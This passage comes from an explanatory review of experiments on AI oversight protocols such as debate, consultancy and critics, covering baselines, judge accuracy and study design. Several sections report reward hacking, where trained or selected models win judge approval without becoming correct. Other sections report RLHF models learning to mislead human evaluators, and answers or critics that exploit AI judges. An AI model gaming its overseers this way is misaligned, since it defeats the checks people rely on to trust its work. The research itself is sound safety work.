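Carro and colleagues found a similar problem when Claude Sonnet 4 judged without being instructed to hold a particular belief. Its accuracy was slightly higher after debate (79%) than after assigned consultancy (77%), but it had been about 85% before either. The drop after debate could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that debate had helped.

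The judge alone can also be too easy a baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who answers without help usually has less information than one who hears a debate, particularly when the debaters can quote a hidden text. Beating this baseline shows that the extra information was useful. To test whether the debate was a good way to deliver it, an experimenter needs another group that gets the information in a simpler form, such as a list of relevant quotations.

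### People with a chatbot in 2022

The result of the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues beat two baselines. They tested a chatbot on four-option questions, some from exams in many subjects and others about short stories. People had five minutes per story question, too little time to read a story of about 5,000 words.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
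| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot outperformed the chatbot alone, but the size of their lead depends on how hard the experimenter tries to get good answers from it. They led by about 18 points when the chatbot picked an option without writing out its reasoning. Their lead fell to about 10 points when the chatbot wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the version that another model rated best. A fair test of the AI alone should use the best prompting available, because a developer who didn't need human judges would use it.

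The number of people matters as well. When four people without the chatbot voted on the exam questions, with confident votes counting for more, they scored 66%, the same as the chatbot's best score. Four people with the chatbot scored 78%. The chatbot added 12 points to the group's score, compared with 18 to the average person's.

The experiment was small, with five people working on each set of questions. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories), because sandwiching needs people who are less capable than the AI. With those two included, average unaided accuracy would have been about 63% on the exams and 57% on the stories, still below the chatbot's best. But they acknowledge that excluding the two people makes it harder to see cases where the chatbot doesn't help.

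Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers can't do. This feedback could have taught them when to believe the chatbot. But they improved by less than a point between the first and second halves of their work with it, so the feedback probably explains little of the gain.

Confidence rose more than accuracy when people used the chatbot. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. On the story questions, people were very underconfident without the chatbot, but with it their average confidence was close to their accuracy.

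### How much of the gain came from checking?

In Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from Bowman and colleagues, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the chatbot were the main source of the gain, one might expect longer conversations to end in right answers more often. The opposite pattern is the basis for the suggestion that people answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

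A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole gain on the exam questions. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will be right about 57% of the time, which matches the accuracy of the people without help. If they instead give the chatbot's answer whenever they don't know, and the chatbot is right on 57% of those questions, their accuracy rises to 43% + 57% × 0.57, or about 75.5%. The real participants with the chatbot scored 75.4%.

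The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know, and that the chatbot does as well on the questions people find hard as on the others. It probably does worse on the hard ones, which would lower the 76%.

The message counts are also weaker evidence than they look. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. Someone who was only deferring to the chatbot could have asked once and stopped, yet successful conversations averaged about four messages. The reanalysis shows that the gain need not have come from checking the chatbot's work, but some of it still may have.

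On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, while participants achieved 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants said they asked the chatbot for quotations and looked them up in the story. This checking may explain why they did better than the simple strategy would.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by recording each person's answer to a question before they use the chatbot. If nearly all the gain over the chatbot came from questions people had already answered correctly, they were mostly contributing their own knowledge. Bowman and colleagues' data don't allow this comparison, because people answered different questions with and without the chatbot.

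### Why the gain would shrink

Someone who answers when they know and defers to the AI otherwise can beat it only on questions that they know and the AI gets wrong. In the calculation above, people know the answers to 43% of the questions and the chatbot gets 43% of those questions wrong, so they beat it by about 18 points. If the AI improves to 90% accuracy on the questions people know, their lead falls to about 4 points, and at 99% it falls to less than half a point.

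When people defer to an AI, their accuracy keeps rising as the AI improves. A developer who compared them only with people working alone would see the protocol's results improve with every new model, even as people's own contribution disappeared.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, on subjects that most people know little about, participants did slightly worse than the AI alone. Newer models make suitable questions harder to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that most of the tests it considered with checkable answers had either unreliable labels or scores so high that they left little room for improvement.

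A protocol that helps people check reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves might keep working for longer, since it doesn't require them to know the answer. An experiment can test whether a protocol helps in this way by using questions that judges working alone get right no more often than chance.

### Assigned or open consultancy

Most experiments on debate compare it with assigned consultancy, which gives judges plenty of wrong answers to catch. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this baseline is too easy to beat. They argue that a win for debate shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That doesn't show that debate is better than the way people already use AI, though it is still worth confirming, since judges might find two opposing arguments more confusing than one.

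The wrong answers in assigned consultancy may also be unusually easy to reject. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did about equally well with assigned and open consultants who argued for the right answer. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges did worse if the consultant had chosen it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an AI makes its own mistakes mainly on hard questions, while an assigned consultant has to defend wrong answers to easy questions too.

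The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 70% of the time with debate and 60% with assigned consultancy. Suppose the consultant had instead chosen its own side (open consultancy) and been right 84% of the time, as Kenton and colleagues' consultant was on questions without a hidden text. Suppose also that judges had accepted its correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before (84% and 63%). They would have been right about 76% of the time, 6 points more often than with debate. With these acceptance rates, open consultancy leads to higher accuracy than debate when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time.

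The judges in this calculation score higher only because the AI makes fewer errors for them to recognise. A more accurate AI doesn't raise judges' scores in debate in this way, because every debate still has one right side and one wrong side.

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that researchers should use open consultancy as the baseline because it is simpler than debate, and that anyone proposing a debate should show that the extra debater is worth having. Roger also pointed out that assigning sides can waste an AI's abilities. Suppose the only way to find out whether a complicated mathematical statement is true is to do a long calculation. An AI that has to defend one side may avoid the calculation in case it favours the other. A consultant that is free to choose its side can do the calculation first and then argue for the result.

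According to one reply to Roger's post, a single argument gives a non-expert too little information to judge an answer. An AI could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and the judge might accept whichever one they saw. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose. According to another reply, overseers would in practice concentrate on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. The share of wrong answers they review could then be much closer to the 50% in assigned consultancy.

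Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have a more basic objection to judging protocols by accuracy. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are usually truthful, OpenTrust would be more accurate than almost any protocol that relies on a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. In a quick test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, but a future AI with a reason to mislead might not. They propose instead measuring how much more an AI gains from arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

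### Open consultancy with AI judges

Kenton and colleagues' results show that judges can be highly accurate even when they trust blindly. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, but their accuracy was high because the consultant was usually right.

Roger questioned the weaker judges' scores, which at first looked too low. Kenton and colleagues then found that they had accidentally used the judge's preferred answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. With the error fixed, weak judges scored about as well as the strong AI did alone, which is what they would have scored by simply deferring to it.

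Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the AI's preferred answer and the other has to oppose it. For weaker judges, overall accuracy was lower in open debate. But judges rejected the AI's wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones. Open consultancy is therefore better for getting as many right answers as possible from a mostly reliable AI, while open debate is better for catching its mistakes.

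Roger makes a similar distinction in a comment on these results and regards open consultancy as a way to find out what an AI believes. Its poor performance when the AI believes something false is therefore unsurprising. An experimenter who wants to know whether a protocol catches honest mistakes can still use open consultancy as a baseline, but should look mainly at cases where the AI is wrong.

The opposing debater in open debate has to disagree even when the first answer is obviously right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed this handicap. One AI wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. The open consultancy condition had no critic.

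The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which, like balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. It also penalises judges who are often mistaken when they call a solution correct or when they call one wrong.

| Stronger AI and judge | Problems | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
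| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In each of these pairs, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judges mostly checked the critic's claims for themselves. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critique to read.

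The improvement could have come from running a second AI. The researchers tested this on the programming problems by replacing the critic with a second independent consultant, which used a similar amount of computing power. For the pair that had benefited from a critic, the second consultant did not help as much as the critic had. The researchers didn't run this test on the logic problems, where two of the three improvements occurred.

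The experiment also included a condition in which the judge saw the solution but no argument for it. Without this baseline, a critic could look helpful merely because it undid the consultant's persuasive effect. On the logic problems, the one-sided explanations helped judges recognise correct solutions but also made them accept more wrong ones. The critic's first message accounted for practically all of the gain, so a shorter protocol with one answer and one criticism worked as well as the full debate.

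### Open consultancy with human judges

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Their own two protocols, one giving people arguments for both answers and the other a list of points to check, didn't beat open consultancy overall. Carro and colleagues' experiments from October 2026 don't provide such a test either, because their consultant had to argue for an assigned answer.

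The results with AI judges are encouraging but may not carry over to human judges, who can't rerun a program in their heads or compare every square of two logic puzzles as thoroughly as a model can. But the two failures came from judges that stopped checking once they had a critic, and people might avoid this with the right instructions.

In the obvious next experiment, an AI would answer each question once, and people would be randomly assigned to see either its answer and argument alone or the same answer and argument followed by a criticism. Because both groups would judge the same answers, differences in the AI's accuracy couldn't affect the comparison. A third group could see the answer with no argument at all.

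### The better of the two alone

Research on human–AI teams often uses a stricter baseline, the higher of the scores that the person and the AI achieve alone. In a meta-analysis that Recchia and colleagues summarise, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experimental studies published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

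Results varied widely around the average. Combining people with AI tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on tasks where they created content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most oversight experiments involve a decision and an AI that is better than the judge, so simply deferring to the AI should be hard to beat.

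The result may be less discouraging for newer systems, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the studies were also about AI assistance in general, so their results are as much a reason to develop better protocols as a reason to doubt them.

More recent work by Berger and colleagues suggests another baseline. In their procedure, a person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. Across ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than letting people see the AI's advice and decide. When the AI was right, the procedure reached the right answer about 10 percentage points more often, because people who saw the advice often kept their own wrong answers.

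If an oversight protocol can't beat this procedure, it may not need any conversation between the judge and the AI. But part of the procedure's advantage comes from the AI being right much more often than wrong, so the procedure could do considerably worse on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It also offers little protection when people and the AI make the same mistake.

Experimenters who compare a human-AI team with its better member working alone should decide in advance which member that is, or identify that member using separate questions. Suppose a person and an AI are both right 70% of the time in the long run, and each answers 100 questions. One will usually score higher by chance, and the higher score will average between 72% and 73%. A team that is also right 70% of the time would then appear to have lost 2 or 3 points by working together.

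### What a rational judge could have scored

A protocol can produce a disappointing result because it gave judges too little useful information or because judges used good information badly. The baselines described so far can't separate these causes, but the score of an ideal judge can. This judge has the same information as the real judges and knows how often each kind of information accompanies a correct answer. Guo and colleagues use such a score as a benchmark for reliance on AI.

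Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right. Two protocols each add a critic that either objects to an answer or doesn't. Real judges score 72% under both.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 30 wrong answers | 21 | 9 |
| Objections to the 70 correct answers | 14 | 6 |
| Score by accepting every answer | 70% | 70% |
| Real judges' score | 72% | 72% |
| Rational judge's score | 77% | 73% |

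Under both protocols, most of the answers the critic objects to are wrong, so the rational judge rejects all of the answers it objects to and accepts the rest. Under protocol A, the judge makes 21 correct rejections and 56 correct acceptances, for an accuracy of 77%. Under protocol B, the figures are 9 and 64, for an accuracy of 73%.

The real judges gained only 2 of the 7 points available under protocol A. They might do better if they were trained, given a clearer display or told how often the critic's objections are justified. Under protocol B, they gained 2 of the 3 points available, so better judges could add at most 1 more point, and the developer needs a better critic instead.

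Even informative objections sometimes can't improve accuracy. Suppose the critic objects to 21 of the wrong answers but also to 28 of the correct ones. Answers with an objection are wrong 43% of the time, compared with 18% for the others. Because answers with an objection are still more likely to be right than wrong, a rational judge who is paid for accuracy accepts them too and scores 70%.

The same objections become useful if the experimenter scores judges differently. A rational judge could report 57% confidence in answers with an objection and 82% in the others, which improves the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.194. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the judge should reject every answer with an objection. The experimenter therefore has to choose a scoring rule before calculating the benchmark, and the rule should reflect how the verdicts will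 be used.

The rational score is easy to calculate when the only information is one yes-or-no signal. A debate transcript contains far more information, and nobody knows the best way to use it. Experimenters can still find a lower bound on the rational score by giving the same transcripts to stronger judges, or by training a model to predict the correct answer from them. If either does much better than the original judges, and didn't already know the answers, the transcripts contained useful information that the original judges missed. If neither does, the transcripts may still contain useful information that all of them missed.

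The model also needs to be tested on transcripts it wasn't trained on. Otherwise its accuracy may reflect chance patterns in a small training sample, and the benchmark will be too high for any real judge to reach.

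## Testing the protocol when the AI is trained to win the judge's approval

Most of the experiments described so far used an AI that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. When a developer uses an oversight protocol for training, whatever the judge approves becomes more common, including wrong answers that look right to that judge. A judge who does well at the start may therefore do much worse later.

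Picking the AI's highest-scoring answers has a similar effect to training and is easier to calculate. Suppose a judge accepts any answer it scores above 0.60. Half of the AI's answers are correct and score 0.80, 45% are plainly wrong and score 0.40, and 5% are wrong but convince the judge more than the correct answers do, so they score 0.95. The AI now writes several answers to each question and submits the one with the highest score.

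| Answers written per question | Average score of submitted answers | Submitted answers that are correct | Judge's verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 77% | 81% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 44% | 44% |
| 64 | 0.94 | 4% | 4% |

With one answer per question, the judge looks excellent. A little selection improves the AI's answers because it mostly removes the plainly wrong ones. Further selection fills the submissions with convincing mistakes that were originally rare. The average score rises throughout, so a developer without ground truth would see only steady progress. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the AI earns more reward without doing the task better, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

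### Approval and correctness in a 2024 experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer. Another wrote Python programs. The rewards were automated substitutes for human approval. For the passages, a separate model predicted approval, based on people's ratings either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, a choice based on a pilot study in which evaluators had mostly tried a few simple cases.

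People then judged 250 questions of each kind without knowing whether the answers came from before or after training. The 35 evaluators for the passages had three minutes per question and could read the text. The ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
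| Passages, ratings of chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. For programs, approval and evaluators' errors rose by almost the same amount. If correctness had not changed at all, nearly all of the additional approvals would have gone to wrong programs. The students spent slightly longer on each program after training and ran slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

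Evaluators also accepted, with 100% confidence, more wrong answers about the passages. But Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, so they didn't pay by a proper scoring rule. A student with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 for claiming certainty and $2 for saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues warn readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities.

### A dispute about the training

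In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report serious problems that they found by inspecting the code. During training, the model that answered questions saw only the beginning of each passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too short to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The model that gave the rewards didn't see the passage at all. Neither model had much chance to learn which answers were right, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn more reward.

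The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have limited information too. Fluri and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this.

They repeated the training for one of the two passage rewards, the one based on chatbot ratings, but used a newer model and full passages, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't improve, but probably not all of the reward hacking.

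Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, the other passage experiment or the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because a competent developer would normally give the AI enough information to answer correctly.

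Newer experiments with AI judges have also found that approval can rise without accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics problems. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even if the judge passed every correct answer, it must also have passed 65% of the wrong ones at first and 92.5% at the end.

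Zhou could see this because the experiment hid a set of correct answers from the judge. A second AI judge isn't a safe replacement for such answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against one AI judge learned to produce outputs that exploit AI judges, and so also scored well with a stronger judge and on a popular benchmark.

### Making debaters more persuasive without training them

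Training is expensive, so some researchers select the AI's most persuasive outputs instead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters wrote several versions of an argument, and another model, which couldn't see the story under discussion, picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments after a model criticized them.

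Twenty debaters, built from four language models, then played a tournament. The researchers rated each debater using Elo, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The rating measures persuasiveness and can be calculated without ground truth, because it depends only on which debater the judge chose.

Khan and colleagues then used the correct answers to give each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it defended the right answer and one for debates in which it defended the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. If a debater's rating is 200 points higher when it defends the right answer, a judge should choose correctly in about 76% of debates between two copies of it. More persuasive debaters therefore made AI judges more accurate.

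More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, partly for an arithmetic reason. In assigned consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who accepts 90% of the consultant's answers can't be right more than 60% of the time, even by accepting every correct one. Debate has no such limit, because a judge who accepts one side has to reject the other. A fall in accuracy in consultancy could therefore just mean that judges have become more willing to accept any answer. Khan and colleagues analyzed consultants defending right and wrong answers separately and found that selecting for persuasiveness helped those defending wrong answers more.

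In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by selecting from a model's outputs, which takes fewer resources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win approval but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. But on a set of visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Choosing the most effective criticisms made no clear difference, though the study had only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect.

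Selection only picks from arguments the AI would sometimes have written anyway, and it does so separately for each question. Training can produce a habit that wins approval on many questions and make it common on all of them. Arcadia Alignment therefore considers success under selection necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

### Training debaters on verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate to its end from each. They then trained the model to favour the speech that left the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in the model's side. This training didn't use the correct answers.

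The debater's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points on 433 test questions. A consultant trained the same way persuaded the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The consultant was right half the time, so the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers each rose by about 14 points.

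Arnesen and colleagues also tested why debate did better. Across all stages of training, judges were right an average of 68% of the time with one consultant, 77% with a debate, and 75% with two consultants who argued for different answers without seeing each other's arguments. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

An untrained judge, GPT-4o, also assessed the same models. The win rates that the two judges gave debaters correlated at 0.98, but the win rates they gave consultants correlated at only 0.51. Some of what the consultant had learned apparently worked mainly on the judge it had trained with. Adding a second judge is an easy way to detect this, though it can't reveal weaknesses that both judges share.

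In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the AI always had to defend an assigned answer, so training could improve its arguments but not its answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the AI choose its answer in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition mathematics problems. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, except in a separate run that rewarded correct answers directly.

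They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. To calculate it, multiply the number of correct answers accepted by the number of wrong answers rejected, and subtract the product of the two kinds of error. Then divide by the square root of the product of four totals: answers accepted, answers rejected, correct answers and wrong answers. For the earlier hypothetical protocol X, this gives

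(285 × 15 − 85 × 15) / √(370 × 30 × 300 × 100) ≈ 0.16,

compared with 0.40 for protocol Y.

| Reward during training | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge reads the solution and a criticism | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its highest level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

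The correlation between verdicts and correctness fell steadily without the critic but persisted much longer with it. Debate's lead in peak accuracy is small, and the paper's 99.87% probability that debate is better overstates the certainty, because the calculation assumes that repeated attempts at the same problem are independent. Kenton and colleagues consider the later stability more important, and for a developer it is, because without an answer key nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

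The stability may partly reflect gentler training. To keep debate training stable, the researchers changed the model only a quarter as much at each step and used only half of each batch to train it to solve problems. But slower training probably isn't the whole explanation. When they matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up afterwards. Training the version without a critic equally gently would give a fairer comparison.

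The result also depended on a word limit for the critic, set between 50 and 150. In early trials without a limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate would usually exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A report that "debate works" should therefore name the restrictions, and a developer who changes them needs to test the protocol again.

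In another experiment, the researchers trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved slowly when its task was to lead the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. According to Kenton and colleagues, these problems were easier and the model had largely mastered them before training, which could explain some of the difference.

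The AI can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, but after harsh criticism accepts only 30% and 5%. If the solver is right 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy falls from 82% to 43%. But a correct solution is now six times as likely as a wrong one to win approval, so the solver still gains by being right.

### The agent score difference

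Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed a measure of this incentive, the agent score difference. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. Let *t* be the probability that the judge gives the AI's answer when it is true, and *w* the probability when it is false. The measure is

agent score difference = log *t* − log *w*.

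If the judge gives a true answer 80% confidence and a false one 60%, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. A positive value means the AI scores better by telling the truth. The judge accepts both answers, so their accuracy in assigned consultancy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy doesn't reflect the AI's incentive because it depends only on which side of 50% the judge's confidence falls.

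In OpenTrust, the imagined protocol in which the judge always believes the AI, *t* and *w* both equal 1, so the agent score difference is zero no matter how accurate the verdicts are.

To avoid infinite scores, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score in their experiments. Their formula, as written, simplifies to 2(*t* − *w*), which is 0.4 in the example. If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, *t* and *w* become the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the measure is twice Youden's J. In assigned consultancy, the measure is also a rescaled version of the average probability that the judge gives to the correct answer.

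The two versions can move in opposite directions. For the judge who faced harsh criticism, the acceptance rates fell from 90% to 30% and from 50% to 5%. With these rates as *t* and *w*, the logarithmic version rises from 0.59 to 1.79, but the Brier version falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An experimenter should use the version that matches the reward in training. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the solver with the share of the judge's votes it won, so *t* − *w* is the natural choice for that reward.

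Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On the Brier version, which has a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on the format. Scoring the AI by how far it agreed with a judge who had heard no argument gave 1.24, and assigned consultancy gave between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate's lead over the judge alone is only 3 to 5 percentage points in the probability given to the correct answer, which is weak evidence with 100 questions and one judge.

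An average can also hide questions on which lying earns the AI more reward than telling the truth. Suppose *t* − *w* is +0.4 on 90 questions and −0.3 on ten. The average is +0.33, but an AI that always chose the answer with the higher reward would be wrong on those ten. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst cases, and researchers could report the share of questions on which *t* − *w* is negative. The test still depends on how well a current AI can lie when told to. An AI trained to win the judge's approval may learn to make false arguments that the current AI would never write.

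### What each kind of test supports

| The AI in the test | What a good result supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The protocol helps these judges check this AI's present work | Training on the verdicts could make rare convincing mistakes common |
| Selected for persuasiveness | The protocol withstands the most convincing arguments the AI already produces | Training could find new arguments that work on many questions |
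| Trained on the verdicts | The protocol withstood this amount of training with this judge and task | Longer training, a stronger AI or a different task could expose other weaknesses |

A test with a fixed AI is enough for someone who wants help checking an existing system and won't use the verdicts for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is a fixed-AI test even though it treats verdicts as reward labels, because nobody trained the stronger model on those labels. Its results show how good the labels would be at the start of training.

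The most useful results from a training test are the AI's accuracy and the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, measured repeatedly on hidden questions. Researchers should continue the test well past the point of highest accuracy and report the later results too, because stopping at that point requires an answer key that the developer won't have in real use.

None of the debate-training experiments used human judges. The best evidence that debate helps people comes from experiments, such as Carro and colleagues', in which the debaters were not trained to win over the judges. Training against live human verdicts would be slow and expensive. A cheaper test would train debaters against an AI judge and have people judge debates from several stages of training, with new judges at each stage so that nobody gets used to the debaters' style.

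## Sizing the study and analysing the results

A study that is too small can fail to detect that a protocol helps judges, and researchers who choose what to report after seeing the data can make a useless protocol look good. Researchers can prevent most of these errors if they decide the sample size and what they will report before the first judge starts.

### Writing the plan down first

Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan in a public archive before they collect data. The plan states the hypotheses, outcomes, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis. A researcher who measures accuracy, agreement, confidence, trust, Brier score and time without a plan has six chances to find an improvement. If the protocol had no effect and the six outcomes were unrelated, at least one would differ significantly at the 5% level about 26% of the time. In practice the outcomes are related,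 which lowers this figure, but trying different subgroups and exclusions raises it again.

The primary outcome should be accuracy, reported separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Researchers also need to specify in the plan which of the two determines whether the protocol succeeds. For most protocols, that should be accuracy on AI-wrong cases, with accuracy on AI-right cases used to measure any loss from extra caution. Confidence and trust are secondary outcomes, and a rise in either can't make up for a failure on the primary one.

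Recchia and colleagues preregistered eight hypotheses for their first study. One was that reading arguments for both answers would widen the gap between how far people moved towards the AI's right answers and towards its wrong ones. They found no significant effect with the planned model (p = 0.45) or with a simpler one (p = 0.48). People who read both arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but this finding came from an unplanned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result.

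Exclusion rules need the same treatment. Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension questions. Liu and colleagues dropped 31 of 400 people for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Such rules can affect groups unequally. For example, if one protocol gives judges more to read, a fixed minimum time will exclude fewer of its careless judges.

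Excluding people by their score can hide the effect being studied. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, tested whether rating one's confidence affects performance on a reasoning test, but dropped everyone who solved two or fewer of the 12 problems. That removed 23 of 125 people in one experiment and 41 of 162 in the other. If the ratings had made some people give up, this rule would have removed them from the results.

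### How many judges

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant difference if the true effect has a certain size. For two groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent verdicts needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a rise from 70% to 78% takes 7.85 × 0.3816 / 0.0064, or about 468 verdicts per group.

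Verdicts from the same judge aren't independent, because a good judge tends to be right repeatedly. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one judge's verdicts are. It is 0 if judges don't differ in accuracy and 1 if each judge is always right or always wrong. With *m* verdicts per judge, the required number of verdicts is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, called the design effect. For ten verdicts per judge and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the study now needs about 890 verdicts per group, or 89 judges.

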